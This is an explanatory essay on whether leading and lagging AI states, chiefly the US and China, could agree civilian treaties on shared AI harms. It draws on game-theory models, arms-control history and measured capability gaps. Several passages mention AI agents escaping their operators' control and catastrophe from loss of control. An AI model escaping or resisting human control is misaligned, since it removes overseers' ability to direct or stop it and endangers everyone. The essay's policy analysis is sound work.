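# Could leading and lagging AI states make treaties on the harms they share?

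## What is an AI treaty based on shared harms?

An AI treaty based on shared harms is an agreement between states to limit the side effects of AI development that damage all of them, no matter whose companies built the system. It differs from arms control, in which states limit the weapons they hold against each other. The United States and China have the strongest AI developers, compete hard over the technology and trust each other little, so a treaty on military AI looks out of reach for now. Yet both would suffer if criminals anywhere could download a model that breaks into hospital networks, or if a company could no longer stop a system it had built. Perhaps these shared risks are enough for rivals to reach an agreement.

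### Externalities and shared harms

In economics, a negative externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people other than those who decide to do it. A factory that dumps waste into a river pays for its machines and workers but not for the fish it kills downstream, so it dumps more than it would if it had to pay for the fish too. Within a country, the government can tax the factory or ban the dumping. When the river crosses a border, no government has authority over both states, so they have to bargain.

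A shared harm is a negative externality of AI development that hurts both the leading and the lagging state, whichever of them causes it. The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable AI systems, at present the United States. A lagging state is any state behind it, whether a close rival such as China or a country with no developer near the frontier. Even without a treaty, a government has some reason to prevent the harm its AI development does at home, but it doesn't take into account the harm done abroad.

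Nobody sets out to cause a shared harm, so in principle both states would be glad to be rid of it. This is not true of damage that one state does to another on purpose. If a government uses AI to break into a rival's power grid, it intends to harm the rival, and promising to stop would mean giving up something it values.

However, the same tool can do both kinds of damage. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of cyberweapons that the US government developed and criminal groups later stole and used, which put Americans at risk along with everyone else. It also notes that pathogens escaped several times from Soviet biological weapons laboratories. States developed these weapons to gain an advantage over their enemies, but the weapons became shared harms once they were stolen or escaped. Treaty drafters therefore have to consider how damage arises, because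 a list of harmful tools will not separate the two cases.

### A precaution that neither state takes alone

Suppose two states each have an AI industry, and each can require a precaution, say longer safety tests before a company releases a new model. The precaution costs the state that takes it 4. It prevents damage of 3 at home and 3 in the other state. (Read the units as billions of dollars if that helps.)

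A state that takes the precaution alone gives up 4 to avoid 3 in damage, a net loss of 1, while the other state gains 3 without acting. If each government considers only its own interest, neither acts, and both suffer all of the damage. If both act, each gives up 4 and avoids 6 in damage, 3 through its own precaution and 3 through the other's, for a net gain of 2.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
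| Neither acts | 0 | 0 |
| Only A acts | −1 | +3 |
| Only B acts | +3 | −1 |
| Both act | +2 | +2 |

So an agreement is worth 2 to each side. But if A takes its precaution, B gets 3 by secretly skipping its own and only 2 by keeping its word. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise alone is not enough, so a party that breaks the agreement must expect to lose more than the 1 it gains, often because the other side would stop cooperating too. In a self-enforcing agreement, each party keeps its word because breaking it would leave that party worse off, so no court or police are needed.

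A treaty helps only if the precaution costs too much for each state to take it unprompted, but less than the 6 it saves. If it cost 2, each state would take it without a treaty. If it cost 7, both states would do better to accept the damage.

The example also treats the two states as equals, though one leads and the other lags. The leader probably has more dangerous systems to be careful with, so it has more to give up. Either state may also worry about relative gains, meaning how its position changes compared with its rival's, even if a treaty would benefit it.

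### What counts as a treaty, and what "outside the military domain" means

In international law, a treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under that law, whatever its title. American constitutional usage reserves the word for agreements that two thirds of the Senate approve. The broader sense is more useful here because a "memorandum" between two governments can bind them as firmly as a document called a treaty, if they intend it to.

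Governments have several weaker things to choose from:

- A joint statement records what governments think or intend. It creates no legal duty, and a government that ignores it risks little more than embarrassment. In the table above it would leave the numbers almost where they were.
- A hotline is a channel through which one government can warn another or ask what is going on. It can limit the damage after an accident, but a hotline alone obliges nobody to prevent the accident, or even to pick up the phone. Incident notification goes further, since it is a duty to tell another state promptly about an AI accident that may affect it.
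- A shared standard spells out what a careful developer does, such as which tests to run before a release. Companies can adopt it voluntarily, or governments can write it into their own laws.

Standards were the most developed of these for AI a few years ago, but they were still limited. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) found early work by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, but little help with implementation and little oversight or certification. A treaty may still need a standard, because until two states agree on what counts as taking the required precaution, neither can show that the other has broken the treaty.

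An agreement "outside the military domain" restricts what civilian developers and agencies build, release and report, and leaves armed forces and intelligence services as free to use AI as they were before. The distinction is blurry because it depends on how AI is used, and the same general-purpose model can help a hospital and a military command. Stafford and colleagues apply the term "AI weapons" to every use of AI by which a state seeks more relative power, including logistics and disinformation. Under that broad definition, a good deal of civilian-looking work would count as military. An agreement on shared harms would therefore have to name the activities it covers rather than rely on the word "civilian" to define its scope.

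### Where the idea comes from

Much of the reasoning comes from work on technology races. In their preliminary 2022 draft, Stafford and colleagues built a mathematical model of two states competing to be first to use a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, or go ahead with either a safer version or a more capable one. Choosing the more capable version improves a state's odds of finishing first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt its rival as well.

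In this model, the lagging state's behavior depends on how far behind it is and how much it fears the other side winning. If it is far behind, or could accept losing, it holds off from the risky technology unless it catches up. If it is close behind a rival whose victory it fears, it cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. Safety research alone may not solve the problem, because a safety improvement can raise the total risk by tempting states to deploy a more powerful version than they otherwise would. These are theoretical results about what such incentives could lead to, and they don't predict what the United States or China will do.

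Ho and colleagues, a group from AI companies and universities, applied the concept of externalities to AI governance. They listed dangers that cross borders, including AI help with chemical weapons, AI-written malware and accidents in high-stakes uses. They argued that a state's own rules may not protect it, because both the products and the damage arrive from abroad. Competition makes this worse by giving each government a reason to regulate too little. The group outlined four international bodies: an expert commission, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor them, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint project for safety research.

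They expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they thought the major powers could share an interest in the safety of advanced systems. They largely left open how to get states to join, but speculated that access to frontier AI might be an inducement.

### Who leads and who lags in late 2026

If the race models are even roughly right, the gap between the two states matters a great deal. It also determines how long a precaution protects anyone if only the leading state takes it.

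Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of AI capability. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data stop at the end of 2025.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI systems for the British government, published results for two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The results cover only one skill. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, modify them and run them without the developer's safeguards. The strongest American models are closed, and users can reach them only through an interface the developer controls.

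AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one that was five months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. The range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag, because V4-Pro did worse on the network attack than a seven-month-old American model that was itself behind the frontier.

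AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking abilities might become available without safeguards. It warns that its results cover only cyber capabilities and don't support conclusions about others.

Later cyber results suggest that the gap has stopped narrowing. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

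Broader measurements give a somewhat larger gap than AISI's. In May 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The tests that DeepSeek chose to report imply a gap of only about two months. V4 Pro scored within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

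CAISI is part of the leading state's government, so it is hardly neutral. But it fixed its set of tests before it saw the results, and developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen, so its figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's selection. DeepSeek itself concedes a lag of roughly 3 to 6 months in its technical paper, as CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank) points out. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

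The most recent estimates disagree on whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the best public American model scores 65 on one widely used index and the best Chinese one scores 47. It forecasts that the gap will grow to as much as nine months as the United States restricts access to chips and American companies make distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) harder.

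Bloomberg Intelligence sees the opposite trend. Its analysts found that DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. But this is only one benchmark, and CAISI's results show that a Chinese model can draw level on one test and trail badly on another. The gap between countries is also different from the gap between open-weight and closed models, which has been four months since January 2026 by Epoch AI's count.

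These comparisons suggest an American lead of six to eight months in overall capability. The true lead may be longer, because the comparisons use public release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

The same article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not benefit from American progress through means such as distillation and cheaper second-hand training data. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore prefer to ask what would happen to the gap if the United States slowed down.

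This affects the need for a treaty, because if American restraint also slows Chinese developers, it prevents some of the damage that Chinese systems would otherwise do in the United States. In the worked example, the home benefit would rise from 3, and once it passed 4 the United States would gain by acting alone. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. But the estimate relies on limited evidence about how much distillation contributes, and governments may not act on such estimates anyway. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer (*Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

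Most other states are in a weaker position than China. France has a serious developer in Mistral, whose Medium 3 model scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025. The best Chinese models at the time scored about 139, and OpenAI's o3, released the month before, scored about 147. Most countries have no comparable developer. They are also exposed to shared harms, but they have no frontier developers to restrain, so they cannot trade precautions with the leading state.

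## Why is a military AI treaty harder, and can a treaty leave military AI out?

The safety tests in the worked example left both states better off by 2, and neither lost when the other gained. Military limits rarely work that way, because a government mostly wants a weapon to give it an advantage over another government.

### Relative gains

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons governments enter arms control talks. It describes how the Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. Both sides can benefit from stability, but they can't both gain an advantage over each other.

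Suppose a lead in military AI is worth 5 to the leading state and -5 to the lagging state. Without a treaty, there is an even chance that the lagging state catches up and the lead disappears, so on average the lead is worth 2.5 to the leading state. Each state also spends 2 on the race. A treaty that ends the race saves each state 2, but its effect on their ranks depends on where it sets the limit.

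| | Leading state | Lagging state |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty | +0.5 | −4.5 |
| Treaty freezes the lead | +5 | −5 |
| Treaty makes the two equal | 0 | 0 |
| Treaty halves the lead | +2.5 | −2.5 |

The lagging state refuses a freeze because it would save 2 but give up a chance of catching up that is worth 2.5. The leading state refuses equality because it would also save 2 but give up an expected lead worth 2.5. But both gain 2 if the treaty halves the lead, and any treaty that leaves a lead worth between 0.5 and 4.5 makes both better off than racing.

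So a concern for rank doesn't rule out a deal. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that, because arms races are expensive, there should always be some agreement that gives each side what the race would have given it and saves the expense. Even a government that insists on superiority should want it at the lowest price.

The two sides still have to agree on a point within the range. The lagging state prefers a lead worth 1, while the leader prefers a lead worth 4. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with identifying this tension between the shared benefit of a deal and each party's wish for the best terms.

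States would also struggle to specify what they had agreed on AI, because unlike warheads, which negotiators can count, half a lead in AI has no good unit of measurement. Estimates of how far one DeepSeek model lagged ranged from two to eight months.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, doubt that anyone could offer the United States or China enough to make either give up a significant lead. They think limits would be easiest to agree on before one country pulls far ahead. Leaders may also overestimate how long a lead will last. President Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had told him it soon would.

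### Inspections reveal more than they check

Arms control is rare, even if a mutually beneficial deal nearly always exists. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because the monitoring needed to catch cheating also helps an enemy.

They model two states. One can arm in secret, and the other tries to watch it. In each period the arming state decides whether to invest in new weapons at a cost *k*, and the investment succeeds with probability λ. If it succeeds, everyone finds out. If it fails, the watching state still detects the attempt with probability τ. Keeping the deal saves the two sides a surplus *S*, and the watching state can offer up to all of this as a reward for compliance. Let *G* be what the arming state gains from having the new weapons, compared with being caught. Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, a deal without inspections is possible if

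[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward the arming state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. With the invented values λ = 0.2, *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, it expects to gain 5. If the watching state detects only one failed attempt in ten, the arming state expects to lose 2.8, so it cheats. The deal holds only if the watching state detects at least three failed attempts in eight.

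Spies and satellites may be enough to detect cheating. If they aren't, the state being watched has to let in inspectors, who will also see other things, such as where its defences are weak. If the watching state learns enough, it would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the deal. Because of this trade-off between transparency and security, no deal works when detecting cheating takes more openness than the watched state can safely allow.

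Coe and Vaynman trace this problem through three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers capped battleships, which took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. They failed to cap armies and air forces. France wanted inspections because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain refused because it feared inspectors would see how little it had in its stores.

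After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed UN inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also guarded his life, and the CIA had people on the inspection teams while the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman interpret the obstruction as an attempt to protect himself rather than to hide weapons, and say the United States took it as proof of guilt.

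AI looks especially hard to limit by treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control in their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by Perry World House and the research organisation RAND. Military and civilian AI look nearly the same, so inspectors would need extensive access to tell them apart. But AI is used so widely in a country's economy and armed forces that such inspections would expose both.

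Nuclear technology has only the first of these problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors inside the plant learn little about the country's tanks, aircraft or car factories. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They expect that inspectors checking a general-purpose model would probably need its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it.

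In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) disagree about the most alarming case, a state project to build superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task). They argue that such a project would look quite different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy, so rivals could verify that nobody was running one. That may be true of a secret government programme with its own site and staff, but it is less convincing for today's frontier companies, which train ever stronger general models and sell them to the public. Inspectors could not tell from the building what a developer hopes the next training run will produce.

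### Fear of a sudden breakout

A breakout happens when a party drops its limits and gains a decisive advantage before others can respond. In the model, if *G*, the gain from new weapons, rises from 30 to 60, the expected gain from cheating rises to 11, while the most a cheat can lose is the whole surplus of 10. Even perfect detection wouldn't be enough to deter cheating in that case.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore ask how long a violation takes to discover, how long a breakout takes, and whether other states could stop it in the time between. They add that no major power will sign if the treaty's collapse would leave it worse off than before. These conditions are hard to meet for AI. If a treaty allowed large data centres for civilian work but banned certain military training runs, a state that wanted to cheat would already own the machines and would only need to change what they ran.

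The size of the gain from a breakout is disputed. If AI improves armed forces gradually, a few months of secret progress may not matter much. Katzke and Futerman argue that the opposite assumption, that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any other, undermines the case for racing. A rival that shared this assumption would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The builder might also lose control of a system assumed to be capable of defeating a superpower.

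They conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and races only if it expects the other to. This is an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example, because a state that was sure of its rival's restraint would not want to cheat. But it holds only if leaders believe in the danger as firmly as they believe in the prize, and it would fail if they were as optimistic about being ahead as Truman was.

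Lagging states may also see less at stake than the literature on AI races assumes. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, and then to copy the results and put them to better use.

### Have major powers ever given up a powerful weapon?

Emery-Xu and colleagues listed arms control treaties back to the mid-nineteenth century. They found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, and they explain away three apparent exceptions:

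- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that endangered their own users and added little to a nuclear arsenal. It had no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union violated it flagrantly.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit after the superpowers had largely lost interest in weapons there.
- The ABM Treaty limited missile defences that didn't work well. The United States withdrew once they began to look viable.

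Some arms treaties are harder to reconcile with the claim. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the battleship, then the main measure of sea power, and for more than a decade the great powers spent less on large warships. But the treaties capped the number and size of a familiar weapon, and the signatories went on arming in other ways. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of land-based missiles and accepted intrusive inspections, after finding a way to limit what inspectors would see. Both kept other nuclear missiles that could do much the same job. The major powers also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an international inspectorate, but they had nuclear weapons or powerful conventional ones as well.

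It is a little too easy to defend the claim by finding a substitute in every case, since almost any weapon has some substitute if one looks for it afterwards. The record better supports the more modest conclusion that rivals have placed limits on weapons they could count or do without. AI is currently hard to count, and both Washington and Beijing seem to think they need it. The two governments have said they agree that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this does not limit either country's AI development.

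Even successful arms control agreements proved fragile. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* notes that the parties abandoned the INF Treaty and two other agreements that had steadied East-West relations, and that Russia left the transparency process of the New START nuclear treaty in 2023. Vaynman's 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, offers some hope. According to New Books Network's summary, she finds that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader or unrest, can make adversaries more willing to agree.

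### Two laws that leave defence out

If military limits are out of reach, negotiators could simply exempt military AI. Legislators in Europe have already done so.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, obliges its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Article 3 excludes matters of national defence entirely. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and the party's democratic institutions.

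The EU AI Act, also from 2024, bases its exemption on purpose. Article 2 exempts AI systems that are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Recital 24, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, explains that the provider of a system sold for both military and civilian purposes has to comply with the Act, though the military use itself stays exempt. If someone later puts a military system to civilian use, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use.

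The drafting is therefore manageable, but these exemptions apply mostly among friendly states, which have little reason to fear that a neighbour will hide a weapons programme behind them. The United States and China would suspect each other of doing so. Emery-Xu and colleagues see a similar weakness in national rules. Some countries ban work on biological and chemical weapons except when the government does it to develop countermeasures. Such rules restrain companies but are hard to enforce against a secretive defence establishment.

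### One model, two uses

Warships and cargo ships have different designs, but the same frontier model can serve both military and civilian users. It comes out of one training run, in a data centre full of general-purpose chips, and anyone with access can use it. Vaynman and Volpe mention that Anthropic announced in November 2024 that it had put its Claude model into a top-secret environment to help the US nuclear weapons agency evaluate risks. At the time, ordinary customers were using Claude for tasks such as writing emails.

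The same goes for the machines that AI controls. Fighters in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war quickly turned commercial drones into weapons, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to cut some such conversions from months to hours. AI also removes visible clues to military use. A warship with no crew needs no cabins, so a robotic cargo vessel with missiles in its hold could look like any other.

A treaty that exempts the armed forces can still affect them. Suppose it makes companies test each frontier model for an extra three months. If the armed forces get their best AI from those companies, the delay reaches them too. The leading state may then see a civilian safety rule as a cut in its military lead, and worry again about relative gains. Precautions that barely slow development should cause less trouble, such as better protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained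 model.

### Three ways to draw the line

A treaty could exempt military AI by user, binding companies, universities and civilian agencies but not armed forces or intelligence services. This is simple to write, but governments can avoid the treaty by having a ministry of defence take over a project or give the developer a contract, so that the same staff carry on outside it. The exemption would also cover systems that hurt everyone once they escape their owners' control, like the stolen American cyberweapons that Stafford and colleagues describe.

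A treaty could exclude military AI **by facility**, with the parties listing their civilian data centres and applying the rules only there. Buildings are easier to observe than purposes. But a developer could do the restricted training at an exempt military site and bring the finished model back. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that running a model takes far more modest equipment than creating it, so the model is much harder to track afterwards. And if an army rents space in a commercial data centre, inspectors must either stay out of part of the building or risk seeing what the army does there.

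**By type of harm.** A treaty could instead name the damage it covers, whoever causes it. It might cover the release of a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, or the escape of an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks using tools such as a browser) from its operator's control. Armed forces could use AI as they liked so long as the damage didn't spread. But a government could evade the treaty by misdescribing what happened. It could call the escape of a military system a secret operation and report nothing, or call a deliberate attack on a rival an accident. The parties might also learn of a violation only after the damage was done.

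For shared harms, drawing the line by type of harm seems the best of the three options, because it depends on how the damage arises rather than on whether the people involved are military. It would probably also need some facility rules to require precautions before anything goes wrong. A determined government could still cheat, but it would gain less by exploiting these loopholes than by cheating on a military limit, because it would also suffer the harm.

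### The "AI cartel"

Vaynman and Volpe think efforts to control AI itself will fail, so they propose making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would set standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might have to carry a verifiable watermark, run on distinct hardware or come from development sites with no connection to civilian networks. Members would audit one another. Outsiders who wanted military AI or security guarantees would have to follow the standards too.

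Rivals might want this because a visible weapon deters better than a hidden one, and because each would have less reason to suspect all of the other's civilian projects. It would also preserve the option of limiting particular weapons later. Long-range missiles and space rockets offer a loose precedent. In the 1960s they were deployed in similar ways, but by the 1970s the superpowers kept their missiles in hardened underground silos and launched their space rockets from above ground. This difference, which nobody had planned as arms control, let observers tell the two apart.

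Companies could also have reasons to join. American chemical firms took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets might have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark identifies only the systems that someone has marked. A cheat would leave it off, and an inspector would find what looked like a civilian model. Vaynman and Volpe count on audits to catch this, which brings back some of the transparency problem they set out to avoid. They accept that the cartel works only under certain conditions. The first state to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most economically valuable work) must not gain an overwhelming advantage, disguising weapons must not bring a large or lasting advantage, and the rules must not weaken a member by exposing company secrets.

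They also expect the major powers to reach important milestones at nearly the same time. An American lead of six to eight months may or may not be short enough to fit that expectation. If it is, the cartel would make the boundary of a shared-harms treaty's military exemption clearer, although a treaty that sets the boundary by type of harm could work without the cartel.

### Does talk of an arms race block civilian rules too?

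Leaving military AI out of a treaty may not help if governments treat all AI as a source of national power. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for a widespread belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead of its rivals. Abiri cites Vice President Vance's warning at the 2025 Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI's warning to the US government that the Chinese Communist Party is determined to overtake America by 2030. The US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules that year, though it never became law. Abiri argues that the same belief reduces international coordination to declarations without force.

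Emery-Xu and colleagues think international rules for civilian AI could make civilian systems safer but would not stop a military race. They are probably right. A treaty on shared harms doesn't have to stop the race, but it does have to survive it, while politicians on both sides argue that any precaution helps the enemy.

The best reply is Abiri's own. He accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation doesn't serve it, because technical leads vanish quickly, good rules need not slow innovation, and a race without safeguards makes every country less safe.

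His argument about leads is the weakest. He relies on a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, but CAISI's later tests point to a wider gap. He also confuses matching a given American model with eliminating the American lead. A rival may match each model within months while the United States stays ahead, because American developers have built better ones by then. A government that cares about rank could reasonably value that lead.

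The argument about safety holds up better because it doesn't depend on who is ahead. If a company skips safeguards and its model helps someone make a biological weapon, the leading state is in danger however large its lead. So even a government that cares only about its own security has a reason to accept some civilian rules, and to want its rival to accept them too. This danger gives Washington no reason to accept a rule whose main effect is to let Beijing catch up, so negotiators would do well to leave such rules out.

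## When does a shared harm give both sides a reason to agree?

A government that fears both a disaster and its rival has to weigh one danger against the other. Several recent papers use game theory to work out how bad the disaster must be for restraint to be the better choice. None of the papers measures the danger, so their numbers are only illustrations, but the papers help identify the assumptions on which an agreement depends.

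### Race or pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues model two states that each choose between racing to build superintelligence and pausing. They try to show that a pause can serve a state's own interest, whereas critics of a moratorium argue that each state would always do better to race. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. Those two have a stake in the conclusion, but readers can check the algebra for themselves.

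The model has five variables:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the leading state's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. Zero means the two are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and the loser gets 1 − W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of a catastrophe that follows from loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Both states pay it. A safe win is worth 1, so C = 2 means a catastrophe twice as bad as winning is good.
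- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, the state with the better programme almost always wins. When it is high, luck matters more.
- s is the safety level. A state that pauses has s = 1. A state that races has s = 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers put the chance of disasters on this scale at 10% or more.

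A pause in this model is temporary. If both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, and it wins safely. The leading state keeps its better odds of winning, so a pause is easier for it to accept than a permanent ban would be.

### How bad the catastrophe has to be

Take Δ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1. If both states make the same choice, the leading state wins 73% of the time and the lagging state 27%. Suppose W = 1 and both are pausing.

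If the lagging state starts to race, its chance of winning rises by 35 percentage points, from 27% to 62%. But it also accepts a 9% chance of catastrophe (15% of 62%), in which it loses the prize of 1 and suffers a further loss of C. Racing stops being worthwhile once C reaches 2.79. The leading state has less to gain because it is already more likely to win. Racing alone raises its chance of winning from 73% to 92%, at a 14% risk of catastrophe, so it stays with the pause once C reaches 0.39.

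In general, a state keeps pausing while its rival pauses if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1, with B = (1 − s)/σ

Here P is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and B measures how much speed a state gains by racing. If the rival is racing, a state pauses only if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

This second threshold is always higher, because a state that pauses alone gives its rival a better chance of winning. With the same values of s, σ and Δ, the formulas give these thresholds for C:

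| | W = 1 | W = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state, if the lagging state pauses | 0.39 | below 0 |
| Lagging state, if the leading state pauses | 2.79 | below 0 |
| Leading state, if the lagging state races | 4.31 | 0.06 |
| Lagging state, if the leading state races | 13.42 | 1.88 |

The lagging state is harder to persuade than the leader, like the laggard in the race model of Stafford and colleagues that is close behind and fearful. The leader might be able to offer it technology in exchange for restraint. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) cites a result by Stafford and Trager that a leader with a big enough lead gains by sharing some technology with a rival that leaves the race.

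### Four possible outcomes

Roussel and colleagues look for stable outcomes, in which neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. They find and name four kinds of situation. The ranges below are for W = 1.

In "Preemption", the only stable outcome is for both states to race. With the values above, this happens whenever C is below 2.79, even if both governments know that racing may end in ruin.

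In the "Trust" range, where C is between 2.79 and 4.31, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Diplomacy can help most here, because each state mainly needs reassurance that the other will pause too.

In "Safe Harmony", where C is above 4.31, the leading state would pause whatever its rival did, and the lagging state would then prefer to pause too.

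The fourth situation, "Subversion", requires a bigger lead. The leading state pauses because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the lagging state races because it sees a chance to overtake. This is never stable at Δ = 0.1 but becomes possible once Δ passes about 0.13. At Δ = 0.2, it happens for any C between 1.35 and 3.56. The lagging state then has a 38% chance of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% when both race. The leader's pause alone removes more than half of the danger in this case, but the leader gives up much of its advantage.

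These ranges change a good deal with the assumptions. If racing carries a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, the lagging state's threshold for joining a mutual pause rises from 2.79 to 4.75. If σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold drops to 1.19, because extra speed then adds less to a state's chance of winning. In the model's equations somebody always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues instead describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, and a government with that doubt might behave differently.

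### Does leaving out military AI lower the stakes?

The thresholds for W = 0.2 look much more promising. Both states would keep to a mutual pause even if the catastrophe did no harm beyond destroying the prize. Once C passes 0.06, the leading state would pause first and the lagging state would follow.

There is only a partial case that negotiators could move from the first column of the table to the second by leaving military AI out of the treaty. The case is that W partly measures how quickly winning brings a military advantage, so a low W could describe civilian AI. Roussel and colleagues don't make this argument.

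However, W describes the technology the states are racing for. A treaty that exempts the armed forces does not change what the winner gains, because the same frontier model can serve civilian and military users. W also covers general hostility between the states, which a treaty on a narrow subject does not remove.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint safety work could itself advance a rival's strategic capabilities or expose sensitive information. For example, two states estimating the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks on their infrastructure might have to tell each other how that infrastructure works. Few governments would consider sharing this information low-stakes, even though the subject is civilian.

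A more reliable approach is to choose precautions that cause little delay. In the model, a state that pauses slows down in proportion to the risk it removes, but real precautions need not work that way. If W stays at 1 and a precaution removes the same 15% risk with a fifth of the delay, B falls from 1.5 to 0.3 and the lagging state's threshold drops from 2.79 to 0.26. Securing model weights might be such a precaution, but a long halt to training clearly isn't.

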